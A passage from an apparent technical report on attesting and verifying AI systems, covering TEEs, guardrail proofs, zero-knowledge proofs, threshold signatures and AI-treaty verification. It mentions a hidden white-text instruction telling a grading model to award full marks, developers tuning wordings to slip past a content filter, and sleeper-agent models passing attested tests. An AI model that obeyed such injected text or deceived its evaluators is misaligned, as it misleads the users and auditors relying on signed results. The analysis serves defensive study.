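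A valid signature proves that a response came from a program that included the guardrail, but not that the guardrail made the right decision. In the team's tests, the content filter, Meta's Llama Guard 3, missed 46% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its warnings were about harmless ones. The guardrail's code has to be public for the check to work, so a dishonest developer can also test different wordings on a copy until one gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while showing them a valid proof.

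The private agent is another weak point because it may be able to bypass the guardrail if it can run commands inside the enclave. The team suggests letting developers load only text prompts, which the enclave can't execute as code.

In the experiments, Llama Guard did not run inside the enclave. The wrapper sent each text to it through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to AI models, and the agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in a similar way. The signature covered the code that sent the request and acted on the reply, but not the model that wrote the reply. If OpenRouter had used a weaker filter, every signature would still have been valid. Users of this prototype therefore have to trust Amazon to measure and sign correctly, and OpenRouter and OpenAI to run the models they promise. Jin and colleagues leave it to users to decide whether to trust such outside services, and warn developers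 not to advertise the proof as proof of safety.

### A signed record of what an agent did

Sokolov used the emulated TPM to attest an agent's actions. The agent's software records each action, who authorised it, the inputs and tools used, and the outcome. Each entry links to the previous one, so later changes can be detected. But the operator's own software writes the record, so an operator who had secretly swapped the model could still produce one that looked correct. Sokolov therefore had the TPM sign a hash of the recorded outcome together with the machine's measurements. In the four test cases described earlier, the checking program returned "attested" for the honest record, "contested" for the swapped model and "expired" for the replayed quote, and it rejected the forged outcome before giving any verdict.

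A reviewer would combine the verdict on the machine with a separate verdict on whether anyone had authorised the action. Sokolov finds the combination of "authorised" and "contested" most interesting, where the action was authorised but the machine was not running the stated model. The experiment did not test the authorisation verdict, since every record in it was authorised.

The prototype used emulated hardware, a stand-in model hash and an invented action record. Its checking program didn't trace any certificates back to a manufacturer. No chip vendor vouched for the signing key, so outsiders had no reason to trust the signature.

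Even a hardware TPM signs whatever hash the software gives it. The quote therefore shows that a machine in a certain state submitted the record, but not that the model produced the recorded outcome. To show that, the measurements would also have to cover the program that runs the model and writes the record, and somebody would have to check that this program does both correctly.

Bicakci's design for grant applications, which nobody has built yet, adds a signed record of the input. An applicant might use white text on a white page to hide an instruction telling the model to award full marks. The funding agency therefore strips out hidden text before the model sees the application, and keeps hashes of both the original file and the cleaned text. The cleaning happens outside the TEE, so an auditor would have to repeat it on the original file to check that the agency hadn't removed anything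 else.

### How phones check private AI services

Millions of people use attestation without knowing it when their phone sends a request to one of these private AI services.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers built with Apple's own chips. Apple publishes the measurements of all the software for these servers in an append-only log. An iPhone encrypts its request so that only servers with valid certificates and measurements matching a release in the log can read it. Apple has promised to publish the software itself within 90 days of the log entry, so that researchers can look for back doors. A malicious version could run for up to three months before anyone outside Apple could examine it, but its measurements would remain permanently in the log.

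Apple makes the chips, writes the software and runs the servers, so its customers rely on one company for almost everything. But it takes physical attacks more seriously than Intel and AMD do. Staff photograph each server's components in high resolution before sealing the server, and an outside observer watches further checks at the data centre. For Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), a public audit report, Ernst & Young examined how Apple prepared these servers between May 2025 and April 2026. Companies normally hire their own auditors for such reports, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system.

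In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) lists three layers of hardware: NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, Intel processors with TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, any component that could leak a user's data must pass attestation under at least two trust roots from independent vendors. Apple also keeps an append-only list of the Google machines it accepts, so a key stolen from another Intel processor shouldn't be enough to get a machine accepted.

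WhatsApp uses AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs to summarise messages and suggest replies. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains how the app checks a server:

1. The app connects through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address from Meta, and sends a nonce.
2. The server returns a quote that covers the nonce, its measurements and a new public key.
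3. The app follows the certificates to AMD's root key, which is built into the app, and checks that the firmware is recent enough.
4. It checks that Cloudflare has signed log entries for the server's software and that Meta has not revoked any of it.
5. If everything matches, the app encrypts the messages with a key that only the phone and this server hold.

Cloudflare's log has no Merkle tree, and Meta describes it as a simple log that a third party maintains. Users therefore depend more on Cloudflare's honesty than they would with Certificate Transparency, whose proofs let them detect whether a log's history has been rewritten.

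Google's phones check much less. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that a phone talks only to servers that can use a certain secret key, which Google lets them use after its own systems have checked their attestation. The phone relies on Google to have checked the hardware's evidence, rather than checking it against a public log itself. Google publishes hashes of the software and plans to let outside experts inspect the evidence.

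Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the design, and ten consultants spent a total of 100 person-days on the work. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) conclude that the design protects users well against a rogue employee, but that data could still leak if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". For instance, Google's central system could approve an altered server that copies every request. They consider this risk unavoidable, because Google also builds the AI chips and could hide a leak in them.

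They are right that whoever makes the hardware can betray its users. But a company that would first have to publish the altered software's measurement or tamper with a chip would need more people to leak data, and would leave more evidence, than a company that could do it by approving one altered server. This raises q, the chance of discovery, in the earlier inequality.

Apple, Meta and Google each write the phone software that checks their own service's attestations, so attestation can't remove the need to trust them. An update that skipped the checks would remove the protection, although researchers can reverse-engineer an app and would have a fair chance of noticing.

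### What WhatsApp's measurement left out

Before WhatsApp's service launched, Meta hired Trail of Bits to look for faults. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of high severity, from 12 weeks of work. Several would have let an attacker read private messages while every attestation check passed.

The worst faults came from inputs that the measurement doesn't cover and the server's operator can change. If one of these inputs can load new code, a matching measurement is almost no evidence of what the server will do.

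Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes two faults of this kind. The server read a settings file after the hardware took its measurement. One possible setting, LD_PRELOAD, makes a Linux program load extra code when it starts. A dishonest Meta employee could have used it to add code that copied every message to another server. Meta now allows only harmless characters in these settings and rejects dangerous settings.

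The second fault was that the measurement did not cover the tables that list the machine's devices for the operating system. The hypervisor supplies these tables, so an attacker who controlled it could have added a fake device with permission to read the protected memory, and the virtual machine would have accepted it. Meta's new bootloader checks the tables, and tampering with them now changes the measurement.

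Despite Meta's resources, its app also missed two standard checks on the quote. It accepted the version number reported by the server's firmware instead of the one in AMD's certificate, so old firmware with known holes could pass as new. The quote also contained no nonce, so someone who broke into a server once could have saved its quote and keys, then posed as that server from anywhere indefinitely.

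Meta fixed 16 of the issues, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed and explained why. After a finding about physical attacks, it restricted which processors the app trusts. Trail of Bits blames the issues on how Meta used the TEE rather than on the TEE itself, and expects other companies to make the same mistakes.

Meta chose and paid its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did, but its auditor still reported eight serious faults. Meta probably gained from hearing about them before launch, when it could still fix them quietly. A factory that had already broken the pollution limit could only lose from an honest report. An auditor's record of reporting faults to a developer who hired it to find them is therefore poor evidence of how it would behave if its report decided whether the product could be sold.

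### Proofs that need no chip vendor

To rely on the signatures in these systems, the relying party has to trust a chip vendor or cloud company. A zero-knowledge proof can replace that trust with a mathematical check. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model, which, much like a hash, fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, the server sends a proof that the committed model produced it from the given input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the server. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, note that checking typically takes much less computation than repeating the calculation.

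It may seem odd that anyone can check a calculation without redoing it. A language model spends most of its time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, and a trick that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s shows how a check can be cheaper. Suppose a server claims that A × B = C, where

```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |        | 43  51 |
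```

The last number should be 50. The checker picks two random numbers, for example r = (3, 5), and calculates:

- B × r = (5×3 + 6×5, 7×3 + 8×5) = (45, 61)
- A × (B × r) = (1×45 + 2×61, 3×45 + 4×61) = (167, 379)
- C × r = (19×3 + 22×5, 43×3 + 51×5) = (167, 384)

The last two results should be equal, but they are 379 and 384, so the server's claim is false. The checker found this without multiplying A by B. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the usual method of multiplying them takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million. If the checker picks each random number from a billion possibilities, a false C passes at most one time in a billion.

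In this example the checker has to know A and B, whereas a zero-knowledge system hides them from the checker. The server commits to the weights and all the intermediate results before it learns the random numbers, then proves that the hidden values pass similar checks. Committing first prevents the server from adjusting a false result to pass the checks.

The relying party still has to trust several things. Somebody has to confirm that the commitment in the proof belongs to the model the evaluator tested. The mathematics and software behind the proof have to be sound. Some proof systems start from a secret number that their creators are supposed to destroy, and anyone who keeps it can forge proofs. Most systems work with whole numbers, so the developer has to round the model's weights, and the model in the proof may differ slightly from the original. If the proof is about a test score, the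 choice of test matters as much as it did in the enclave.

A proof also doesn't hide the user's data from the server. The hospital could be certain which model had processed its patient records, but the cloud operator could have read them too. A TEE both attests which model ran and hides the data from the operator, unless someone breaks it with an attack like TEE.fail.

The main obstacle is time. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs up to 15 minutes of extra work to prove a single token from a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving a 200-token answer one token at a time would take up to 50 hours, although proving many tokens together can save time. The guardrail prototype needed a tenth of a second to sign a whole response. Bicakci considers proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters too computationally demanding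 for routine use, and the largest commercial models are probably much bigger.

#### Checking a random part

Jin, Zhang and their co-authors propose a method that needs less computation but again requires trust in the chip vendor. A model processes text in layers, each working on the results of the one before. The provider runs the model at full speed on ordinary hardware, divides the layers into blocks, and sends the customer hashes of the results at the boundaries between blocks. Later the customer picks a block at random, and a TEE recalculates only that block and compares the results. The TEE never has to hold the whole model, so the method can work for models too large for a TEE's memory.

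A provider that secretly runs a smaller model to save money will get most blocks wrong, and one check will probably expose it. But one that wants to falsify a particular answer can compute every block but one correctly. If there are 20 blocks, a single check catches this only 5% of the time. If the provider does it repeatedly, 60 checks catch it at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Spot checks therefore suit a customer worried about repeated cheating, but not a hospital for which one false diagnosis is a disaster.

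As with the three cloud operators in the earlier example, the comparison also has to tolerate small rounding differences, which could hide small changes.

### A correct hash of an unexamined model

Even a perfect proof of which model is running doesn't show what that model does. In WhatsApp's system, for example, Meta gives researchers access to the programs on its servers but keeps private the models and the system prompts (the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave). The log contains their hashes, so Meta can't give one user a different model without leaving a trace. Outsiders can tell that the model has changed, but they can't tell whether either version is any good.

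Gloria Z suggests that this may not matter much for privacy, because one can think of the weights as numbers that public software multiplies with the user's text. If the software can't send data out, the weights can't either. This is a good argument for a service that only summarises messages, but it is weaker when the model can take actions. WhatsApp's system can now search the web, and the model could include private details in a search query, so Meta has had to add separate safeguards.

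The argument fails for safety because the danger comes from the model's weights. The same published program can run a helpful model or one that explains how to make a nerve agent, and the program's measurement is the same in both cases.

One response is to attest how a model was trained. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presents a prototype by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, and the company Mithril Security. The prototype used virtual TPMs on Microsoft's cloud to sign a statement linking a model's new weights to the data and program that produced them. It covered only fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a new purpose, and only with publicly available data. Relying parties have to trust Microsoft, whose cloud software provides the virtual TPMs.

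Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning "did not introduce any backdoors". They contradict this in their list of limitations, where they write that the project does not yet detect poisoned models or data. A signed list of training data helps only if somebody reads the data and knows what to look for, because a dataset with a few hundred harmful examples among millions of ordinary ones would also have a correct hash.

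They also mention an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves well during tests and badly later. If a developer submitted such a model to an attestable audit, the TEE would hash the right weights, run the agreed questions, and sign an excellent score. Customers' checks would also pass, because the model they use has the same hash. The score would mislead customers about a dangerous model even though every signature was genuine and every signed statement was true.

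## Splitting trust among signers, vendors and operators

In the prototypes, Amazon signed the test scores and guardrail proofs, and Microsoft's cloud signed the training records. Either company, if dishonest or compromised, could have put a valid signature on a false statement. Several designs divide that power among more parties, which can reduce the number of organisations that could deceive the hospital alone. None would expose a sleeper agent that passes every test, because honest signers would all sign the same misleading score.

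### A key that nobody holds

A threshold signature scheme divides a private key into n shares. Any k holders can sign together, but fewer than k can neither sign nor work out the key. The result looks to the verifier like an ordinary signature under one public key.

The method uses a fact from geometry. Two points determine a straight line, but many lines pass through a single point. In a 2-of-3 scheme, the key is the value of a secret line at t = 0, and each share is another point on that line. Holders A, B and C can create such a key without anyone ever knowing it. This example keeps only the remainder after division by 101, whereas real systems use a prime number with nearly 80 digits:

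1. Each holder secretly picks a line. A picks 10 + 3t, B picks 20 + 5t, and C picks 40 + 7t.
2. Each holder tells A the value of their line at t = 1, B the value at t = 2, and C the value at t = 3.
3. Each holder adds up the three values. A gets 13 + 25 + 47 = 85, and B gets 16 + 30 + 54 = 100. C gets 19 + 35 + 61 = 115, which leaves 14.

The shares lie on the sum of the three lines, 70 + 15t, so the private key is 70. Nobody has calculated it, because each holder knows only one line and one share.

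A and B could recover the key as 2 × 85 − 100 = 70, but they can sign without doing so. A Schnorr signature, a common type, contains the number r + c × key, where r is a fresh secret random number and c is a hash that depends on the message. Suppose c is 4. A picks the random number 9 and computes 9 + 4 × 2 × 85 = 689, which leaves 83 when divided by 101. B picks 30 and computes 30 − 4 × 100 = −370, which leaves 34. They send these remainders, which add up to 117, and that leaves 16. Someone with the whole key who used 9 + 30 = 39 as the random number would get the same result, since 39 + 4 × 70 = 319 also leaves 16. The random numbers prevent anyone from working out a share from what its holder sends. FROST, a protocol that the Internet Research Task Force published as RFC 9591 in 2024, adds steps to stop a dishonest holder from exploiting the others' random numbers.

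A chip vendor that splits its root key this way no longer depends on any single employee or site. But if the vendor's own staff hold all the shares, the hospital still depends on the vendor. The hospital also can't confirm the split, because the signature looks the same whether three organisations took part or one person used a complete key. Removing the vendor as a single point of failure would require independent organisations to hold the shares, and each to examine a statement before signing it. DigiNotar's intruder sent requests to a module that signed them, without stealing a key. Splitting the key among three holders would not make this attack any harder if their software signed every request.

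Splitting the vendor's root key would not have stopped TEE.fail either, because that attack extracted a single processor's key, and each processor has to sign its quotes alone.

### Thousands of witnesses

Threshold schemes usually have three to ten holders, according to Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*. In their tests, the cost of one such method exploded beyond about 16. They propose leaving the key with the authority, but making it show every statement to a large group of witnesses before anyone's software will accept it:

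1. The authority publishes a list of witnesses and their public keys.
2. It sends each new statement to a few witnesses, which pass it on to others, and so on.
3. Each witness checks what it can, may record the statement in a public log, and signs it.
4. The signatures travel back the same way. At each step, software adds them together, so the authority ends up with a single signature of about 100 bytes and a note of which witnesses did not respond.
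5. The user's software checks the combined signature and accepts the statement if enough witnesses took part, for example half of them.

With 8,000 witnesses and a simulated round-trip delay of 200 milliseconds, this took about two seconds. The largest test had 33,000 witnesses. Collecting separate signatures became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. Adding the method to a CT log server took 315 lines of code.

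Witnesses make it much harder to use an authority's key in secret. Syta and colleagues point out that someone with the keys of one certificate authority and two Certificate Transparency logs can show a false certificate to a single victim and block the victim's connection to any honest log that might reveal it. If the victim's software requires witnesses, the attacker must also either steal many witnesses' keys or show the witnesses the false certificate.

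A witness can reject a wrong date, a rewritten log or a second program that reuses an existing version number, though it usually can't tell whether a certificate is false. Rejecting reused version numbers would help the hospital because a chip vendor could not secretly sign special firmware for one customer under the version number everyone else uses.

The test showed that the protocol can handle thousands of witnesses, but not that thousands of organisations would volunteer. CT has trouble finding more than about half a dozen log operators. The authority also chooses the witnesses in this design, so a dishonest authority could appoint 5,000 of its own servers. To prevent this, somebody else would have to approve the list, and the relying party would then depend on that approver, as it depends on a browser maker to choose CAs.

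Public logs are now served by far smaller witness networks, such as the one around Sigsum, a log for signed software. Their witnesses store only the latest size and root hash of each log. When a log grows, its operator sends the new root with a consistency proof, and the witness signs if the proof is correct. This takes so little work that a small organisation can watch many logs, but the signature means only that nobody has rewritten the log's history. Browser makers plan to require one to three cosigners for Merkle Tree Certificates. An attacker could conceivably corrupt that many witnesses, but would have no hope of corrupting 4,000.

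### The same test on different vendors' hardware

Amazon was the only hardware vendor in the attestable audit. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running every step on each of several vendors' TEEs, so that each relying party can decide later which attestation to trust. A regulator who distrusts Amazon could rely only on the results from Intel and AMD hardware.

The benefit of splitting trust depends on the relying party's rule for accepting results. If a regulator accepts a good score from any one of three vendors, a dishonest developer can attack the weakest. If all three must agree, the developer has to forge three attestations. But honest results differ a little, as they did between the prototype's set-ups, so the regulator would have to remove the randomness or accept a range of scores. A forger could aim for the top of that range.

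Each extra vendor also increases the risk of a leak. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that one broken TEE would be enough to expose the developer's weights and the evaluator's questions. The developer couldn't get the weights back, and the evaluator would need new questions. This matters less for the hospital's model because its weights are already public. The evaluator could give each vendor's machine different questions from the same pool, so that one leak would expose only a third of them, but the scores would then be harder to compare.

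With Apple's arrangement in Google's data centres, the phone sends its data to one machine, and only after that machine has passed checks under two vendors' trust roots. The second check makes it harder to pass off a fake machine as genuine, and it doesn't require giving a copy of the data to anyone else. It does not help if an attacker can read the memory of a genuine machine.

### Pairing a TEE with a security chip

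Rezabek and colleagues combine a TDX quote with a quote from the server's TPM. They want to stop a proxy attack, in which a dishonest operator runs the confidential virtual machine on a server at home, forwards the TPM requests to a genuine cloud server, and presents the two quotes as if they came from the same machine. On a rented server with no other tenants, the protocol works like this:

1. When the server starts, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology (TXT) measures the host's software, including the hypervisor, into the TPM's registers.
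2. The TPM creates a signing key that it will use only while those registers hold approved values.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the matching public key into its TDX quote.
4. The verifier sends a nonce for each quote, confirms that the TDX quote names the right TPM key, and compares the measurements that appear in both.

With this protocol, the relying party no longer has to trust whoever manages the host's software, because the TPM will not sign for an altered hypervisor. The relying party still has to trust the cloud provider to prevent physical tampering and issue correct certificates, according to *Mind the Gap* by Flashbots, a blockchain company that helped design the protocol. The protocol also works only where the provider gives customers access to the TPM.

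The two quotes are less independent than they look. Intel makes both TDX and TXT, so a serious flaw at Intel could affect both. On Google's ordinary confidential virtual machines, the TPM is software that Google runs. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, this virtual TPM covers the bootloader and kernel, while Intel's module covers the hardware and firmware. If each signer covers a different part, either one can misreport its own part, as in a chain. The relying party gets 2-of-2 protection only for measurements that both signers report. Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, already uses this combination on Google's cloud.

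An attacker who used TEE.fail to steal an Intel key might also get past these checks by renting a genuine cloud server, obtaining a TPM quote from it, and writing that TPM's key into a forged TDX quote. To catch this, the verifier would have to find out which processor the Intel certificate identifies and who owns that processor.

### Who vouches for the building

Several schemes now connect a processor's identity to an owner or a place:

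| Scheme | Who vouches | What the relying party learns | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) | The owner, or another organisation that signs for it | The owner's name | Draft format and open-source tools |
| Google's host registry | Google | That the machine belongs to Google, and its region | In use |
| Proof of Cloud alliance | Several blockchain companies | Which facility houses the machine | Manual inspections; automated checks planned |

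A POE depends on two identifiers: a permanent one that belongs to the processor, and one that the server generates when it first starts and that changes after a factory reset. A cloud provider records the permanent identifiers of the processors it buys. Intel signs a manifest that links them to the server's current identifier, and the provider signs an endorsement that it owns the server with that identifier. A quote comes with an Intel certificate that contains the same identifier, so the verifier can look for a matching endorsement. Someone who extracts a key from a server at home can still forge quotes, but will have no endorsement from a cloud provider to match them.

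*Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel on Intel's forum, announced the first version of the company's tool, which could only extract the identifiers. By July 2026, according to Bronk and colleagues, the tools could also create and check signed endorsements. Their draft lets each relying party decide whose endorsements to accept. It has no way to revoke a single endorsement and relies mainly on expiry dates. The draft recommends short validity periods, but Intel's tool makes endorsements valid for five years by default. Flashbots warns that a server stolen without being reset would keep its identifier and could still pass as a cloud machine. A dishonest provider could also hand over an endorsed server on purpose.

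Google offers a simpler way to tell its own servers from a TDX server in somebody's home. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes a public registry in which a customer can look up the processor's identifier. The record gives the machine's region and when Google last renewed its attestation certificates. Google also puts a hash of the customer's project, zone and virtual machine number into the TDX quote, which makes it harder to substitute a quote from another customer's machine. Flashbots has added the registry check to its software because the check is available today, but would prefer POE, which any hosting company could adopt.

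Google's tool downloads the registry record from one of Google's websites. Unless the record is also signed, an attacker with a false certificate for that site could supply a false record. Command-line programs like this one usually don't check Certificate Transparency logs. The hardware check could therefore depend on every web certificate authority the customer's computer trusts.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance maintains a joint database for owners who can't or won't get an endorsement from a large cloud company. zkVerify (2025), a member, reports that several members check and sign each entry and that none can change one alone, which makes this a k-of-n scheme for custody. But an inspection only shows where a server was on the day of the visit, and an attacker could install DDRop's device in a few minutes afterward. The members also run networks that need more approved machines, so they have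 a reason to be lenient with each other. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that in the first half of 2026 the alliance had no publicly searchable registry, and that inspecting machines one by one would not scale.

### Networks that closed their doors

Before the 2025 attacks, some blockchain networks let anyone with a valid quote join. The WireTap researchers, who had joined Secret Network's test network with a forged quote, advised such networks to require permission in addition to a quote.

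Secret Network (2026) describes how it first barred new machines from joining its network without permission, then relaxed the rule. Under its *Semi-Permissioned Model*, any machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud can join, but others must be on an approved list or be voted in by the network's members. The network may later accept machines with a POE or an entry in the alliance's database. It is also considering splitting its master key so that no machine stores the whole key on disk, though it says this would not fully protect against physical attacks.

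Other networks already had restrictions. Phala kept its master key on a fixed group of approved machines. BuilderNet accepts only operators in cloud environments it has vetted, and checks their IP addresses as well as their quotes. Flashbots, which helps run BuilderNet, notes that the TEE.fail paper also mentions forging quotes from Azure's virtual TPMs, and says the address check would stop such a forger. A network that admits any Azure machine with a valid attestation may be more exposed.

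According to the engineer at Ritual, every network that published a response either had such controls or added them. None said it would stay open to anyone with a valid quote.

A reader saw a contradiction in the engineer's post and asked whether the summary was "TEE doesn't work, we should just trust GCE/Azure/AWS?" The engineer replied that the attacks work when an attacker has physical possession of the machine, so it is consistent to rely on cloud companies that keep attackers away from their machines. The engineer accepted that this concentrates power in a few companies, and that a government could still compel them.

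The reply is convincing about physical attacks. A customer with both a TEE and a custody endorsement is also better off than one who trusts Google alone, because an ordinary Google administrator can't read the protected memory. But the reader is right that the networks now depend on companies they were meant to do without. TEEs were supposed to let strangers join a network without anyone's permission, and since the 2025 attacks that is mostly no longer possible.

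Adding more endorsers would reduce this concentration but increase the chance that one of them endorses a machine it shouldn't. If a network accepts machines endorsed by any of 20 hosting companies, one careless company could endorse a server in an attacker's garage, just as one careless CA can sign a false certificate for any website. Somebody would have to decide which endorsers to accept and when to drop them, as root programmes do for CAs. The hospital's task is easier because it has rented from one company and can reject endorsements from all the others.

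### How independent the parties are

#### Hardware and code

Intel and AMD are rivals with separate keys, but Flashbots points out that the 2025 attacks used similar methods against both companies' TEEs. DDRop also affects both. An owner who has learned to tamper with an Intel server's memory therefore knows much of what is needed to attack an AMD server too. If the two risks were independent and 1% each, requiring quotes from both would cut a regulator's risk to 0.01%, but the regulator gets much less protection than that against this owner. Requiring both gives more protection against a thief at one vendor, because a stolen Intel root key can't certify an AMD processor. A manufacturing fault could still affect several vendors at once, since TSMC in Taiwan makes chips for AMD, NVIDIA and Apple.

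Different organisations also often use the same software. Automata provides code for checking quotes on blockchains, and the engineer at Ritual lists at least seven projects that have built it in. The TEE.fail team got a forged quote past this code. Intel's own library accepted forged quotes too, so the fault was not Automata's. A network gains little from asking seven such projects whether a quote is valid, because they would all run the same check and get the same wrong answer. An audit on three vendors' hardware would be similarly weak if all three machines ran the same faulty test program.

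#### Governments

Intel, AMD, NVIDIA, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon are all American companies, so a single government could pressure them all. A hosting company elsewhere would at least keep the machine under another government's laws. The French company OVH has offered TDX servers since 2024 and could sign its own endorsements, but the quotes from those servers would still depend on Intel's root key. POE also requires an Intel processor, because AMD has announced no equivalent.

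#### Mathematics

Even organisations with different hardware and code, under different governments, may use the same kind of signature. Intel's attestation for SGX and TDX uses ECDSA, a signature method based on elliptic curves. Bronk and colleagues also specify a form of ECDSA for the cloud provider's endorsement. Threshold and witness schemes that use Schnorr signatures usually depend on the same mathematical problem as ECDSA.

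The cryptographic weaknesses that US agencies announced on 2 December 2026 make a failure in the mathematics that signers share more plausible, although nothing published so far shows that any attestation signature is broken. A practical attack on elliptic-curve signatures would let an attacker calculate private keys from public ones. A threshold key would then be no safer than an ordinary key, because the attacker would not need any of the shares. The attacker could calculate the keys of 8,000 witnesses in the same way, or forge both Intel's certificate and the cloud provider's endorsement.

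A relying party could guard against this by requiring two signatures that depend on unrelated mathematics, such as ECDSA and a post-quantum method based only on hash functions. That would be manageable for a few signers but much harder for thousands of witnesses, because the post-quantum standards have no simple equivalent of adding Schnorr signatures together. With ML-DSA-44, 8,000 separate signatures would take about 19 megabytes, compared with the 100 bytes that Syta and colleagues needed.

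Hardware attestation may also be slow to change. The current POE format allows only one signature method, so Intel would have to publish a new version of the format to change the method. An endorsement signed today with the default settings would not expire until late 2031, although verifiers could stop accepting it sooner.

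## Layered verification between states that distrust each other

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit the size of the AI models they train, and each wants proof that the other is complying. The hospital in the worked example could assume that Intel, its cloud operator and its evaluator were not conspiring against it. A state cannot assume this about a rival, which owns the data centres, employs the guards and may be able to give orders to the company that designed the chips. If it can, a quote from those chips is hardly better evidence than the rival's own assurance.

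Nobody has yet built a verification system for this situation, so the evidence consists of design studies and expert judgement. In the most detailed study, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) collected more than 20 verification methods, looked for ways to cheat each one, and asked 18 specialists in areas such as chip security and international relations to point out errors. Such studies can show that there is a plausible answer to every trick proposed so far, but not how often a real system would miss a violation, because nobody has attacked one. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress.

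### Six layers

In their scheme, each state confidentially declares its large computing clusters and what it uses them for. The other state then has to establish four things:

1. The declared work took place as described.
2. The work complied with the agreed rules.
3. The declared clusters did no other large job.
4. There are no hidden clusters.

A state that wants to cheat has to get past only one of these checks. If inspectors had a 95% chance of spotting a false declaration but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the state would build a hidden data centre, and the whole system would catch it only about 30% of the time.

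Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each meant to cover all four points. Every layer ends at a different trust root:

| Layer | How it works | Trust root |
|---|---|---|
| Chip features | The AI chips sign a record of each job they run | The chip's design, its factory and the keys inside it |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy samples of the traffic between chips or servers | The taps, their sealed cases and the computers that analyse the samples |
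| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar instruments measure how hard the chips are working | The sensors, their cases and the computers that repeat parts of the declared work |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations through a protected channel | Employees who are willing to speak, and a safe place to do it |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | The difficulty of keeping a shared lie consistent |
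| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | The state's own agencies |

The chips' own records would be the most precise. Firmware that the owner cannot replace would sign a certificate for each job, recording which code and data produced which model. The chip would also count its certificates, so an inspector could tell if the owner had deleted one.

This layer is also the easiest for a hostile chip designer to corrupt. Leading AI chips have no separate block reserved for security functions, and one expert told Baker and colleagues that security researchers had broken every such block they had got hold of. If a flaw turned up in the circuits themselves, the owners might have to replace the chips. Replacing 4 million NVIDIA H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

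Taps and sensors avoid part of this problem because both states can examine them. Engineers can also add them to existing data centres. But a tap on a link that carries 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so it could keep only samples. Links between chips inside a server are about ten times faster and use proprietary connectors, so taps would probably sit between servers and miss what happens inside them. Taps would also be useless on encrypted traffic unless the owner shared the keys.

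The layers that depend on people need the least new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to its Gemini models, so a large violation would probably involve many potential witnesses. But a government can watch their phones and computers, so Baker and colleagues propose that all relevant employees make regular visits of equal length to an office that the other state secures. The government then couldn't tell from the visits who had reported a violation.

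Intelligence is the only layer that works without the suspected state's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies instead of finding them itself. But a country without strong intelligence services has to rely on another country's findings, which is also a form of delegated trust.

### How independent the layers are

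Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent". They do use different techniques, but several of them could fail for the same reason.

Taps and sensors both depend on a computer that both states trust to analyse their data. If one state secretly controlled that computer, it could defeat both layers. Whistleblower programmes and interviews rely on the same employees, so a small, loyal and closely watched team could defeat both. Baker and colleagues also warn that AI may reduce the number of people needed to build AI, which would leave fewer witnesses.

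Hidden clusters are a problem for all three technical layers. Chips can in principle be designed not to run without approval, but inspectors would first have to find the factories and the older chips that lack this feature. A state that hid a stock of chips before the treaty could therefore evade more than one layer. The layers would also share any weakness in the tests used to decide whether a model complies, such as a failure to expose a sleeper agent.

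Suppose each layer has a 50% chance of missing a violation. If all six were independent, the chance of all of them missing it would be 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. If taps and sensors always failed together, and so did whistleblowers and interviews, there would in effect be only four layers. The chance would then be 0.5⁴, or 6.3%, which is four times as high but still far below the 50% for a single layer.

Some connections between layers make cheating harder. To corrupt the chips, a state needs engineers to find or design a flaw and get it into production, and any of them might reveal it. An interviewee with manufacturing experience said that a change to an existing chip design normally needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail. The personnel layers therefore protect the technical ones as well as adding their own evidence. The most independent combination is probably one technical layer, one layer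 that depends on employees, and national intelligence.

### Hardware built by both sides

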